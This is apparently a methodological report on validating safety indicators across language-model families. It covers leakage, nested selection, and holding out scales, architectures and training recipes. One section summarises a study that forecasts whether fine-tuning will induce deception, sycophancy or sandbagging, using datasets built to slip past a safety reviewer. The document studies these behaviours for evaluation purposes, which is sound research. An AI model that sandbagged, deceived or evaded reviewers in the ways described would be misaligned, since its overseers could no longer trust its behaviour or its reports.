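Leakage occurs when information about the withheld models reaches the rule before the test. Withholding whole families prevents the obvious form, in which a sibling of a withheld model stays in the training part. Other forms remain if the analyst makes data-dependent choices on the full panel and withholds families only for the final fit.

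Choosing a threshold using all the models, including those later withheld, can overstate accuracy. Suppose that a model counts as unsafe when its rate is above 0.4, which makes families B and D unsafe. If the analyst looks at all twelve models and flags those with an indicator value above 12, nine of the twelve are classified correctly. If the analyst withholds B, a threshold of 12 separates the remaining nine models perfectly but misclassifies all three B models as safe. If the analyst withholds C instead, the best threshold moves to 4, which misclassifies all three C models as unsafe. Accuracy with families withheld is therefore at most six in twelve, even if every model in A and D is classified correctly.

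Choosing among many candidate indicators can inflate the validation result more. Four families can be ranked in 24 orders, so an indicator unrelated to safety has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them correctly. If an analyst tries 50 independent indicators of this kind, the chance that at least one ranks the families correctly is 88%. An analyst who picks that indicator after seeing all four families, and only then runs leave-one-family-out validation on it, will often get a good result because the analyst already used the held-out families to choose it.

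Standardisation means rescaling a measurement by its mean and spread. If the analyst computes these over the whole panel, the scale depends partly on the withheld family. The effect is usually small when only the indicator is rescaled. Centring the indicator on each family's own mean is a bigger problem, because an auditor with a single model from an unknown laboratory has no family mean to subtract.

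The test items can also carry information about the withheld family, which is harder to fix. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) describes a benchmark in which models judge whether sentences in 30 languages are grammatical. Linguists wrote sentences to mislead language models, and the benchmark included a sentence only if at least two of five chosen models misjudged it. The benchmark also ranks those five models, which came from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, so they were tested on items selected partly for their own errors.

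To see how much this mattered, Burkert and colleagues rescored every model, for each company in turn, on the items that had qualified without that company's model. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect judgement and 0 for chance. Relative to the rest of the field, Meta's models gained 0.11, DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 each, Google's gained 0.02, and OpenAI's lost 0.01. A shift of 0.11 is large, since the best model in the whole ranking scores only 0.36.

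The penalty also affected models that were not used to choose the items. Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 scored lower because an earlier relative, Grok 4.1 Fast, was one of the five models used. Dropping only those five from the ranking would therefore not have removed the bias.

This check rescores models without predicting anything about them, and detecting grammatical errors is not a safety property. But the same thing could happen in a safety benchmark if its developers keep the prompts that one model failed on. That model's family would look less safe than its rivals, and withholding the family while fitting the rule wouldn't help, because the prompts were already selected for its weaknesses. A fold without this bias would need items chosen without using the withheld family's results, which is possible only if the developers recorded which models failed on each candidate item.

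### Nested selection

An analyst with several candidate indicators has to choose between them inside each fold. Nested selection does this with a second round of validation inside the first. To test on family A, the analyst sets A aside, fits each candidate on two of the remaining families (B, C and D) and tests it on the third, in all three combinations. The analyst then refits the candidate with the best average on B, C and D, and only then predicts A. When B is the withheld family, the analyst repeats the whole process and may choose a different candidate.

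Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, used nested selection with three model families. Srivastava fine-tuned small language models on their own output for nine rounds and tested whether changes in their vocabulary showed that they had degraded. A model counted as degraded when its perplexity on a human-written book (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) reached twice the starting value. This criterion measures language quality, not safety. The candidates were 15 pairs of word-diversity measures, and the data were 660 collections of generated text (381 from GPT-2 models, 171 from Qwen2.5 and 108 from SmolLM2). For each withheld family, Srivastava chose a pair by training on one of the two remaining families and testing on the other, and computed all rescaling from the training data alone.

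| Withheld family | AUROC with nested selection | AUROC of change in number of distinct words alone | AUROC of training round alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.871 | 0.888 | 0.778 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.936 | 0.838 | 0.885 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.900 |
| Mean, each family counting equally | 0.935 | 0.908 | 0.855 |

The last column shows why a baseline is necessary. A detector that uses only the number of self-training rounds a model has been through, and none of its text, reaches 0.855, because models tend to get worse with each round. The vocabulary measures add 0.08 to this, for a mean of 0.935, so the mean alone would make them look more useful than they are.

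Nested selection chose a different pair of measures for each withheld family, so the 0.935 describes the selection procedure rather than any single detector. Srivastava also calls the analysis post hoc because it reuses families the study had already examined. Nesting protects only against bias from choices made inside the loop, and knowledge of all three families could already have influenced which measures were considered.

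The same study also runs a finer hold-out, withholding one experimental setting at a time, such as one language or one fine-tuning method. Fourteen of the 16 settings contained both degraded and healthy text, which an AUROC requires. Nested selection averaged 0.897 across these 14, lower than its average for whole families, although withholding a family should be the harder test. Srivastava points out that the two averages cover different test populations, so the comparison doesn't show that families are easier to predict than settings. Despite the high average, one setting had an AUROC of 0.194, meaning the detector mostly ranked healthy text as more degraded than degraded text.

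### Predicting a family before measuring it

An analyst who has seen every family in the panel can't fully set that knowledge aside, so a stricter test is to write down predictions for a new family before anyone has measured its outcomes. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) did this twice in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*. They predicted how a short round of fine-tuning would change a model's scores in mathematics, code, science, reading and general text. This outcome is a change in capability, so it isn't a safety property either. Their indicator is the model's response to four brief, standard training exercises on unrelated synthetic tasks, and their baseline is the model's current scores.

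The method was developed on Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models, with 27 checkpoints from each family, using leave-one-family-out validation. Two rules each reduced the mean squared error by 39% compared with the baseline. The direct rule is an ordinary regression on the measured responses, and the structured rule assumes that a given kind of training is the same mixture of the four standard exercises in every family.

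Liu and colleagues then stored 540 predictions for a fourth model, GLM-4-9B, before running the training that would test them. The structured rule cut the squared error by 78% and the direct rule by 72%. But for science training, the structured rule predicted the wrong direction every time the change was large enough to have a clear direction. Repeating the training four more times gave the same directions, so noise in the outcome doesn't explain the wrong predictions.

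After the method failed on GLM, they revised it to use whichever rule had done better on each subject in the three original families. This meant the structured rule for mathematics and reading and the direct rule for code and science. They did not use GLM outcomes to choose the rules, but the failure on GLM prompted the revision, so GLM could no longer count as an unseen family. They froze the new version and tested it on a fifth model, Granite-3.1-8B.

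| Prediction rule | Root-mean-square error on Granite |
|---|---|
| Current scores only (baseline) | 1.172 |
| Structured rule | 0.634 |
| Revised method | 0.554 |
| Direct rule | 0.544 |

The indicator clearly helped with the size of the changes but hardly helped with their direction. For direction, the structured rule, which Liu and colleagues had chosen in advance for this purpose, had a balanced accuracy of 0.657, compared with 0.654 for the baseline and 0.5 for guessing. On Granite, the revised method was also slightly worse than the simpler option of using the direct rule throughout.

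These errors are in units of the spread among the training families, which keeps the withheld family out of the scale but makes the unit change from fold to fold. In the three-family development stage, the direct rule's error was 7.77 against a baseline of 9.99. The 0.544 on Granite therefore doesn't mean that Granite was fourteen times easier to predict. It is safer to compare improvements over the baseline within each fold.

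### A case where withholding families costs little

In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) predict a model's score on a full benchmark from its answers to a tenth of the questions. They use 30 other models from a public leaderboard to choose the questions and fit the prediction rule. In one experiment, they withheld a whole model family in each of five repetitions: Qwen (58 or 59 models), Google (20), Meta's Llama (20), IBM's Granite (19) and 01.AI (19).

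The best method had a root-mean-square error of 1.90 when the test models were a mixture of all families, and 1.92 when they came from a withheld one. The uncertainty in that error grew from about ±0.05 to ±0.18, and the rank correlation between predicted and true scores fell from 0.939 to 0.912. Averaging a random tenth of the questions gave errors of 3.51 and 3.34, respectively. Some other methods lost more accuracy when a family was withheld. The error of one that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty rose from 2.33 to 2.61. The published figures average over the five families, so a single badly predicted family might not show.

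Bowyer and colleagues' outcome is a score on a general benchmark, which is not a safety property, and their indicator is a tenth of the same questions. The answers to those questions have to be related to the average over all of them, whoever built the model. Nothing comparable guarantees that a refusal score will be related to what a model does with tools, which is a reason not to expect the same result for safety indicators.

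### The argument for withholding families

The case for the design has four premises.

1. Related models behave alike partly for reasons that the indicator doesn't measure, such as shared post-training data.
2. If a model's relatives are in the training part, a rule can predict the model's behaviour by using the indicator to recognise its family.
3. Validation that withholds single models at random counts this recognition as success.
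4. The next model to which people apply the indicator may have no relatives in the panel, and then there is nothing to recognise.

If all four hold, the relevant error is the one from folds in which the test models have no relatives in the training part.

The first premise has reasonable support. In M-GATE, the later Grok models shared weaknesses with a model from the same family that had been used to select the items. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they reexamined all five of their families. A rule that allowed for differences between families predicted held-out training runs better than one that treated all families alike, with a squared error 17% lower overall and 48% lower for science.

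The second premise holds to very different degrees in different cases. A prediction rule can recognise a model's family only if the indicator's values differ between families and the rule is flexible enough to use those differences. In the twelve-model panel, nearest neighbour uses them fully and a straight line only partly. In Bowyer and colleagues' data, there was little to gain from them. An analyst can measure the effect by running both validation designs on the same panel. A large gap between the two errors means that the indicator's apparent success depends on having models from the same family in the training data.

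The fourth premise is about how people will use the indicator, and no calculation on the panel can establish it. The main objection to the design is to this premise.

### The objection from correlated data

Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, argue that statisticians are too quick to abandon ordinary cross-validation when their data come in related groups. One of their examples is a model in which the outcome has three parts. Translated to a model panel, it reads

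unsafe rate = effect of the indicator + effect of the family + variation of the individual model.

The family effect is the same for every model in a family, so their outcomes are correlated. Rabinowicz and Rosset prove that this correlation alone does not rule out ordinary cross-validation, although many authors assume it does. Ordinary cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate whenever a withheld case is related to its training data in the same way as a future case will be related to the panel (ignoring the small difference in the amount of training data).

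If all future models come from families A to D, each new model will have siblings in the panel, just as each model withheld in leave-one-model-out has siblings in the training part. Recognising the family is then a good way to predict, and the zero error from leave-one-model-out is the right estimate for this use. An analyst who relied on the 0.475 error from leave-one-family-out would discard a useful indicator.

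When the future case belongs to a new group, Rabinowicz and Rosset agree that ordinary cross-validation is biased. Even then they prefer to correct the estimate instead of withholding whole groups. Their correction applies to squared error and to rules whose predictions are weighted sums of the training outcomes. If the new group is independent of the old ones, the corrected error is

ordinary cross-validation error + (2/*n*) Σ<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *h*<sub>kj</sub> Cov(*y*<sub>k</sub>, *y*<sub>j</sub>),

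where *n* is the number of models, *h*<sub>kj</sub> is the weight that the prediction for model *k* puts on the outcome of model *j*, and Cov is the covariance between the two outcomes. The second term measures how much each prediction gained from correlated training cases, which a new family won't provide.

Nearest neighbour is a rule of this kind. In the twelve-model panel, when one model is withheld, its prediction puts all its weight on siblings, so the correction adds twice the variance between families. The four unsafe rates have a variance of about 0.087, so the corrected squared error is 0 + 0.17, or a root-mean-square miss of 0.42. Withholding whole families gives 0.48. The two figures needn't match, partly because the derivation assumes that indicator values are independent draws from a single distribution, whereas here each family has its own range. By either figure, the rule would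 fail on a new family.

Rabinowicz and Rosset object to withholding whole groups for three reasons: the number of groups dictates the number of folds, groups of very different sizes can bias the estimate, and the training data no longer resemble the test data if some groups have different distributions from others. All three apply to model panels. In Bowyer and colleagues' panel, for example, the Qwen family is three times the size of the Granite family. But their correction requires estimating the variance between families from the same few families, and it works only for rules of the right form. It also gives a single number, whereas leave-one-family-out shows which families the indicator fails on. For a small panel, knowing where the indicator fails is probably more useful than a neater estimate of the average.

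### When each side is right

Specifying the kind of future model the estimate is for resolves most of the dispute over whether to withhold single models or whole families. Withholding single models is appropriate if the future model will belong to a release already in the panel and be trained in the same way, while withholding families is appropriate if it will be the first model from an independent laboratory.

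The choice of design is less clear for the next release from a known developer, although having related models in the panel seems to favour ordinary cross-validation. Rabinowicz and Rosset note that this method can be biased even for familiar groups if the group effect changes over time, for instance when data from some cities in one year are used to predict outcomes in the same cities in another year. A developer that overhauls its post-training between releases creates the same problem. Rabinowicz and Rosset also treat the intermediate case of a new subgroup within a known group, where only part of the correlation carries over. That is the statistical reason for withholding a test model's own release but keeping the developer's earlier ones.

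Neither design covers a new family that differs in kind from all the old ones. Rabinowicz and Rosset say that their theorems don't apply when future cases come from a different distribution, and that this situation needs more research. When Bowyer and colleagues fitted their best method to models from the weaker half of the leaderboard and tested it on the strongest 30%, its error rose from 1.93 to 11.36. Averaging scores on a random tenth of the questions, with no fitting, had an error of 3.82. Their best method had lost almost no accuracy when they withheld a family, so a good result on an unseen family doesn't guarantee a good result on a model much more capable than the rest of the panel.

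## Holding out scales, architectures and training recipes

Bowyer and colleagues' method worked on an unseen model family but failed on stronger models, so a panel that passes one kind of hold-out can still fail another. Withholding the largest models tests whether the relation between indicator and property holds for models larger than those used to fit it. Withholding an architecture tests whether the indicator depends on how the network is built, which matters most for measurements taken inside the network. Withholding a training recipe tests whether the indicator responds to the behaviour itself or only to traces left by one way of training the model to show it.

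### A grid of laboratories and sizes

Suppose three laboratories each release a small, a medium and a large model. The indicator reads 10 on every small model, 20 on every medium one and 30 on every large one. The cells give invented rates of unsafe behaviour.

| Laboratory | Small (indicator 10) | Medium (indicator 20) | Large (indicator 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| B | 15% | 20% | 35% |
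| C | 40% | 45% | 60% |

The prediction rule gives each laboratory its own baseline and fits one slope to all laboratories. For a laboratory with no models in the fit, it uses the average baseline of the others. The task is to predict the rate for laboratory C's large model, which is actually 60%.

| Withheld | Models left for fitting | Prediction | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only C's large model | 8 | 57% | 3 |
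| The column: all large models | 6 | 50% | 10 |
| The row: all of C's models | 6 | 28% | 32 |
| Both the row and the column | 4 | 20% | 40 |

Unsafe behaviour rises faster between medium and large models than between small and medium ones, so a rule fitted without the large column extends a slope that is too shallow. Withholding C's row keeps the large models of A and B in the fit, but leaves no data showing that C's models are much less safe. Both designs leave six models, yet one error is three times the other, so the number of models withheld is a poor guide to how hard the test is.

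Withholding both a laboratory and the largest size is the right design if the indicator has to work on a new laboratory's first model and that model is larger than anything in the panel. However, it leaves only four models, from two laboratories and at two sizes, and two sizes are too few to distinguish a curve from a straight line. Real panels are usually less complete than this grid because laboratories release different sizes at different times, and the "large" column may contain models from only one or two laboratories.

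### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

Scale hold-outs have a longer history in research on capabilities, where a scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, training data or computing power. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fitted such laws to existing public models instead of training new ones. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families and reduced each model's scores to three numbers, using principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted averages that capture most of the differences between models. Three were enough for about 97% of the variation. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from these numbers to the score on a harder task:

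score ≈ σ(*β*·*S* + *α*),

where *S* holds the model's three capability numbers, *β* and *α* are fitted, and σ is the logistic function, which keeps the prediction between 0 and 1.

To test extrapolation, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and used it to predict the performance of the other 30. They also fitted all preprocessing on the weaker models alone. On four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, meaning the ability seems to appear suddenly at large scale, the capability numbers predicted the stronger models' performance much better than training compute did.

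On two of the four tasks, both arithmetic, the usual cutoff put many nearly perfect models in the training set. This made it trivial to predict that stronger models would also be nearly perfect, so Ruan and colleagues lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its value. Any safety panel should include the same check, because if most of the weaker models already refuse almost everything, a good prediction for the stronger ones is weak evidence for the indicator.

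Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024, before the next models came out. Four months later they compared the forecasts with 20 newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2-72B, and reported that the forecasts for the emergent tasks had extrapolated accurately. Like Liu and colleagues' stored predictions for GLM, this is a stricter test than a hold-out from existing data. Their evidence for agents is weaker because they withheld only the top tenth of models on each of two agent benchmarks, which left GPT-4 and Claude-2 as test models on one and GPT-4 alone on the other.

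None of this tests generalization to models from a laboratory absent from the training data. A compute cutoff at Llama-2-7B puts that model in the training set and Llama-2-70B, from the same family, in the test set. The preregistered test has the same limitation because the panel already included earlier Llama and Qwen models.

### The baseline of a family nobody has seen

The curve that Ruan and colleagues fitted works without a separate term for each family, because a new model's capability numbers come from benchmarks run on that model, and those scores already reflect what its developer did well or badly. Ideally, a safety indicator's reading would also reflect whatever makes one family safer than another. But if families with the same reading differ in safety, as the three laboratories in the grid do, the rule needs a baseline for each family.

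Maia Polo and colleagues needed one because they wanted to predict benchmark scores for models that nobody had trained yet. Their method, Sloth, predicts underlying skills such as reasoning from the number of parameters *s* and the number of training tokens *t* (pieces of text):

skill = family baseline + *b*₁ log *s* + *b*₂ log *t* + *b*₃ log *s* log *t*.

The slopes are the same for every family. The baseline covers everything else that a family's models have in common, including the quality of their data and their post-training. Because the slopes are shared, one model is enough to estimate a family's baseline, so the main tests kept only the smallest model of each test family in the training data. A further set of tests kept the two smallest.

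An analyst can't estimate a family's own baseline without data on at least one of its models, however much data there is on other families. Maia Polo and colleagues name this as the main limitation of Sloth's predictions. They also tried a single baseline for all families, which allows predictions for a new family. On some benchmarks, this version's errors were similar to those of the full version, and on an agent benchmark they had to use it to avoid overfitting. Separate family baselines therefore aren't always necessary, but an analyst can find this out only by withholding whole families.

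A third option is to treat the unknown baseline as a random draw. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) did this with 285 models from 170 families in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They assumed that family baselines follow a normal distribution, estimated the parameters from all the families together, and gave each prediction as a range. In principle, a new family then starts at the average baseline, with a wide range around it.

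A simplified version shows how much one sibling is worth. Suppose that the slope is known, that family baselines have a standard deviation of *τ*, and that models scatter around their own family's line with a standard deviation of *σ*. If *n* siblings of the new model have known outcomes, the variance of the prediction error is

*σ*² + *τ*²*σ*² / (*σ*² + *nτ*²).

With *τ* = 10 points and *σ* = 5 points, the 95% range is ±22 points with no siblings, ±13 with one and ±12 with two, so nearly all the narrowing comes from the first sibling. A test that leaves even the smallest member of a family in the training data can therefore make a method look far more accurate than it would be on a new laboratory's model.

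Cai and colleagues tested their ranges on large models such as Qwen2-72B and Llama-3-70B, and nearly all the 95% ranges contained the true scores. They removed near-copies of each test model from the training data. To predict the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct, for example, they removed the base model of that size and everything derived from it. But smaller variants of each test model stayed in the training data, so these results apply to models from families the method has already seen. For a new laboratory, the range would also depend on the assumption that its baseline comes from the same distribution as the others. Cai and colleagues describe their families as a working grouping, not a random sample of all possible families.

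### A capability hold-out for misalignment

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the weak-to-strong design to a question much more directly about safety. They try to predict, before training, whether fine-tuning a model on a particular dataset will make it misbehave. Their benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Each case combines one model, one dataset and one failure mode.

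The outcome of a case is yes or no. Chen and colleagues give the model 200 multiple-choice questions about the failure mode, each with one misaligned answer, and sample 20 responses to each question before and after fine-tuning. They count the failure mode as having emerged if the model picks misaligned answers significantly more often afterwards and the increase is larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. This is a proxy for misbehaviour, since a model that picks a sycophantic answer in a quiz may not be sycophantic in open conversation.

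Their forecaster is a logistic regression on four numbers:

- how often this failure mode emerged in the training cases;
- how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure mode, as rated by language models that read a sample of it;
- the highest such rating the dataset gets for any failure mode;
- how often the model picked the misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

They trained the forecaster on 12 weaker models and tested it on the five that score highest on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of capability. The nine test datasets were also new to the forecaster, so all 426 test cases combined an unseen model with unseen data. The failure mode emerged in 95 of them.

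| Forecasting method | AUROC on the 426 cases |
|---|---|
| Forecaster with four numbers | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers | 0.785 |
| Frequency of the failure mode alone | 0.713 |
| Best directly prompted model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.653 |
| Each test model predicting its own behaviour | 0.448 |

The gap between 0.801 and 0.653 comes partly from a difference in information. Predicting from how often each failure mode emerged in the training cases beats every directly prompted model, and those models did not have these frequencies. But this lookup can't distinguish dangerous datasets from safe ones. Within a single failure mode its AUROC is exactly 0.5, while the full forecaster averages 0.79, so the ratings of the data do improve the forecast. Chen and colleagues put the standard error of the 0.801 at about 0.03, but they calculated it by resampling the 426 cases as if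 they were independent. The cases come from only five models and nine datasets, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Splitting models by capability does not separate them by size. Llama-3.3-70B scores 14 on the index and is in the training set, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B has an estimated score of 24 and is in the test set. The list of models in the appendix shows that the split does not separate them by family either.

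| Test model | Index score | Models from the same developer in the training part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 37 | Qwen3.5-4B and four Qwen3 models |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 33 | Nemotron-3 Nano 30B |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28 | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 26 | GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Qwen3.5-9B | about 24 | Qwen3.5-4B and four Qwen3 models |

Of the five test models, all except DeepSeek-V3.1 share a developer with at least one training model, and three come from the same release as a training model. Some are also only modestly more capable than the strongest training models, which score 23. The split therefore tests the kind of forecast that a developer might want for its own next model, or that an auditor might want for a stronger version of a familiar one. It provides very little evidence about how well the forecasts would work for a new developer's models.

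The relatives probably helped the forecaster less than one might expect, because it makes little use of the model. For a given dataset and failure mode, three of its four numbers are the same for every model. The fourth, the rate of misaligned answers before fine-tuning, has a small weight. Chen and colleagues describe the system as mostly an estimator of how hazardous a dataset is. In a breakdown of the training outcomes, differences between models accounted for 19% of the variation and differences between datasets for 33%, while another 40% depended on the particular combination of model and dataset or was noise. The forecaster captures little of the variation that involves the model. Its AUROC is therefore better evidence that the ratings carry over to new datasets than that it can predict how new models will react.

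As a robustness check, Chen and colleagues divided models and datasets at random 200 times and obtained a median AUROC of 0.82, close to the result on the strongest models. This similarity does not establish that forecasting for stronger models is no harder than forecasting for models of similar strength. A forecaster that gives nearly the same answer for every model would be expected to perform similarly on both splits, and random division also leaves relatives of the test models in the training set.

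Related models matter more for another method in the same study. Chen and colleagues gave prompted models a table of results from fine-tuning weaker models on the same dataset, which raised their AUROC from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. When the test model is GPT-4.1, the table can include the result for GPT-4.1 mini. Removing the rows for models from the test model's developer would show how much of the gain remains for a model from a new developer.

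Chen and colleagues would have chosen a worse prediction rule for stronger models if they had relied on their validation set, which contained new datasets but only weaker, familiar models. On that set, flexible methods such as boosted decision trees and neural networks reached an AUROC of up to 0.95, compared with 0.92 for logistic regression. On the stronger models, the flexible methods reached 0.74 to 0.77 and logistic regression reached 0.79. The team had expected this reversal and chose logistic regression by withholding one training model at a time, without using the test results.

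### Architectures

A dense network uses all of its weights to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts network, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many parallel subnetworks, so most of the weights are not used for that token. Some model names give both the total and active parameter counts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token.

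A refusal rate has the same meaning for a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, but an internal reading may not. If an indicator depends on particular units in a dense model's feed-forward layers (the part that experts replace), it has no obvious equivalent in a network that sends different tokens through different experts. Some readings don't transfer at all, such as Noël's measure of how strongly attention connects the words of a sentence, which can't be computed for a network without attention. Architecture hold-outs are therefore most useful for internal indicators. If a purely behavioural indicator fails on a withheld architecture, the cause may well be something else that the withheld models have in common, such as their developer.

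Models that share an architecture usually share a developer too. A laboratory tends to keep one design for a generation because it builds its training software and plans its hardware around that design. When it changes the design, it often changes its data and post-training as well. The resulting set of models can be lopsided, as with the 17 in Chen and colleagues' benchmark.

| Developer | Dense models | Mixture-of-experts models |
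|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 6 | 1 |
| Meta (Llama) | 2 | 0 |
| NVIDIA (Nemotron) | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI (GPT) | Not disclosed (5 models) | Not disclosed |

Withholding every mixture-of-experts model from this panel would also remove all of NVIDIA's and DeepSeek's models, and withholding every dense model would remove all of Meta's. The benchmark tests its forecaster on both architectures, but the training set also includes both, so there is no architecture hold-out.

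The Qwen models are the only ones here that differ in architecture but share a developer. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, is similar in total size to the dense Qwen3-32B, but the dense model uses roughly ten times as many parameters per token. The dense Qwen3-4B is closer in active parameters but much smaller overall. No dense model can match the mixture-of-experts model on both measures, so it makes sense to compare it with both dense models. If an indicator is accurate on the two dense models and badly wrong on the mixture-of-experts model, the architecture is a plausible cause, but a single comparison of this kind is only a reason to investigate further.

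Older panels contain other useful pairs, such as Google's Gemma 2B and RecurrentGemma 2B in Cai and colleagues' collection. RecurrentGemma replaces most of the attention with a recurrent mechanism that carries a summary forward from token to token. The collection also includes the Pythia models, which use attention, and the RWKV-4 models, which don't. Both groups were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. Comparing pairs like these comes closer to isolating the effect of architecture than comparing two companies' flagship models does. Cai and colleagues don't make these comparisons. Their family baseline absorbs differences in architecture and training together, which is fine for predicting benchmark scores but can't show which of the two matters.

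### Training recipes

Developers instil most safety behaviour in post-training, so holding out a recipe is often closer to the real concern than holding out a scale. Capability data support this indirectly. Maia Polo and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, affected instruction-following far more than model size or training data did. Its effects on knowledge were mixed. Cai and colleagues found that the chat version of Yi-1.5 was clearly better than the base version at following instructions but differed little in the other skills.

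Refusing harmful requests plausibly behaves like following instructions in this respect, because post-training shapes both. If so, an indicator can work across a range of model sizes and still break when the post-training changes. Cai and colleagues put a base model and its fine-tuned versions in separate families because they consider the effect of fine-tuning hard to predict from one family to another. This is also a reason not to assume that an indicator validated on base models works on the chat versions.

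A good recipe hold-out needs models whose behaviour researchers know because they deliberately trained it in. Starting from one base model, they might produce sycophancy by training on sycophantic conversations, by training on documents about an assistant that flatters its users, or by rewarding answers that users like, and do the same for other behaviours. They then fit the indicator on models made by two of the methods and test it on models made by the third, holding out each method in turn. They report each result separately, because an average can hide a failure on one method.

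Such a collection also needs harmless models made by each method. Without them, an indicator could succeed by detecting fine-tuning on conversations, whatever the conversations taught. The behaviours and methods form a grid, as laboratories and sizes do. Withholding one behaviour, such as sycophancy, while keeping all the methods tests whether the indicator works on a new behaviour trained in by a familiar method. Testing it on unfamiliar training requires withholding a method.

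Chen and colleagues' benchmark is a collection of this kind, but it lacks one side of the grid. Ten of its datasets each target one failure mode, six contain harmless questions and answers, and 16 come from two real post-training collections, Dolci and UltraChat, most of them with examples of a failure mixed in at 10, 25 or 50%. The harmless datasets serve as both controls and the measure of normal drift. One of them, on health, was also a test dataset, which is a small leak. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the drift without it, eight of the 426 outcomes changed and the AUROC barely changed.

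The held-out test set included all the UltraChat datasets and two of the ten datasets that each target one failure mode. This is stricter than withholding one mixture at a time, because the forecaster never trains on UltraChat mixed with a smaller amount of the same failure. The two targeted test datasets covered new topics and failures, but they were made the same way as seven of the training datasets. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and GPT-5 checked that each one contained the intended failure and would get past a safety reviewer.

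The training method hardly varied either. Every case used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, on 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues list reinforcement learning, pretraining and larger or deliberately disguised datasets as untested. The procedure varied only by developer. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the open-weight models using LoRA with settings they selected, while OpenAI's service determined most of the settings for the GPT models. Holding out the GPT models would therefore also hold out that procedure.

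## How much can be learned from a handful of families

Leave-one-family-out validation gives at most one independent result per family, so the number of families in a panel matters more than the number of models. Even the largest panels have far fewer families than models, and most of their models come from a few developers.

### 192 models from 36 developers

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. The paper's appendix lists every model, so readers can count them by developer.

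| Developer | Models |
|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 36 |
| Mistral AI | 19 |
| OpenAI | 17 |
| Google | 16 |
| Z.ai | 12 |
| DeepSeek, Meta | 11 each |
| Anthropic, MiniMax | 6 each |
| ByteDance, Nous Research | 5 each |
| Moonshot AI, NVIDIA | 4 each |
| Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, xAI, Xiaomi | 3 each |
| IBM, InclusionAI, Inflection, Liquid AI, Reka AI, StepFun, Tencent | 2 each |
| Eleven other developers | 1 each |

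Five developers account for 100 of the 192 models. Only 18 of the 36 developers have three or more models, which is about the minimum for seeing any trend within a family. The number of independent families is probably below 36, because seven models, such as Nous Research's Hermes 3 Llama 3.1 70B and Nex AGI's DeepSeek V3.1 Nex N1, have another developer's model in their name.

The study also contains evidence that models from the same developer resemble each other in safety tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared every possible pair among 134 of the models, 8,911 pairs in all. A 40-question test could distinguish the two models on at least one benchmark in all but 41 pairs. Of those 41 pairs, 24 (59%) were different versions or sizes of a model from the same developer. By comparison, only about 7% of all possible pairs in the full list of 192 models share a developer.

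Because of this resemblance, the study's own held-out tests are weak evidence for a developer outside the list. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built short tests of 25 questions meant to reproduce a model's results on the full benchmarks. They chose the questions using 75% of the models, tested them on the other 25%, and repeated this with 20 random divisions. For strictness of refusal, the short test ranked the withheld models almost as the full benchmarks did (a rank correlation of 0.94, against 0.90 for randomly chosen questions). But if the full list were divided at random in this way, about 92% of the withheld models would share a developer with at least one model used to choose the questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also caution that the same questions may not stay informative for future models.

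### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

How much a second model from the same family adds depends on how alike the family's models are. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this as the share of the variation between models that lies between families:

ICC = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²),

where *τ* is the standard deviation of the family averages and *σ* is the standard deviation of models around their own family's average. At 0, siblings are no more alike than unrelated models. At 1 they are identical, and a second sibling adds nothing.

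Suppose a panel has *n* models in families of *m* models each, and an analyst wants the average of some measurement. With independent models, the variance of that average would be the variance of a single model divided by *n*. Correlated siblings multiply it by

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC,

because each model shares part of its deviation from the overall average with its *m* − 1 siblings. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent models that would carry the same information.

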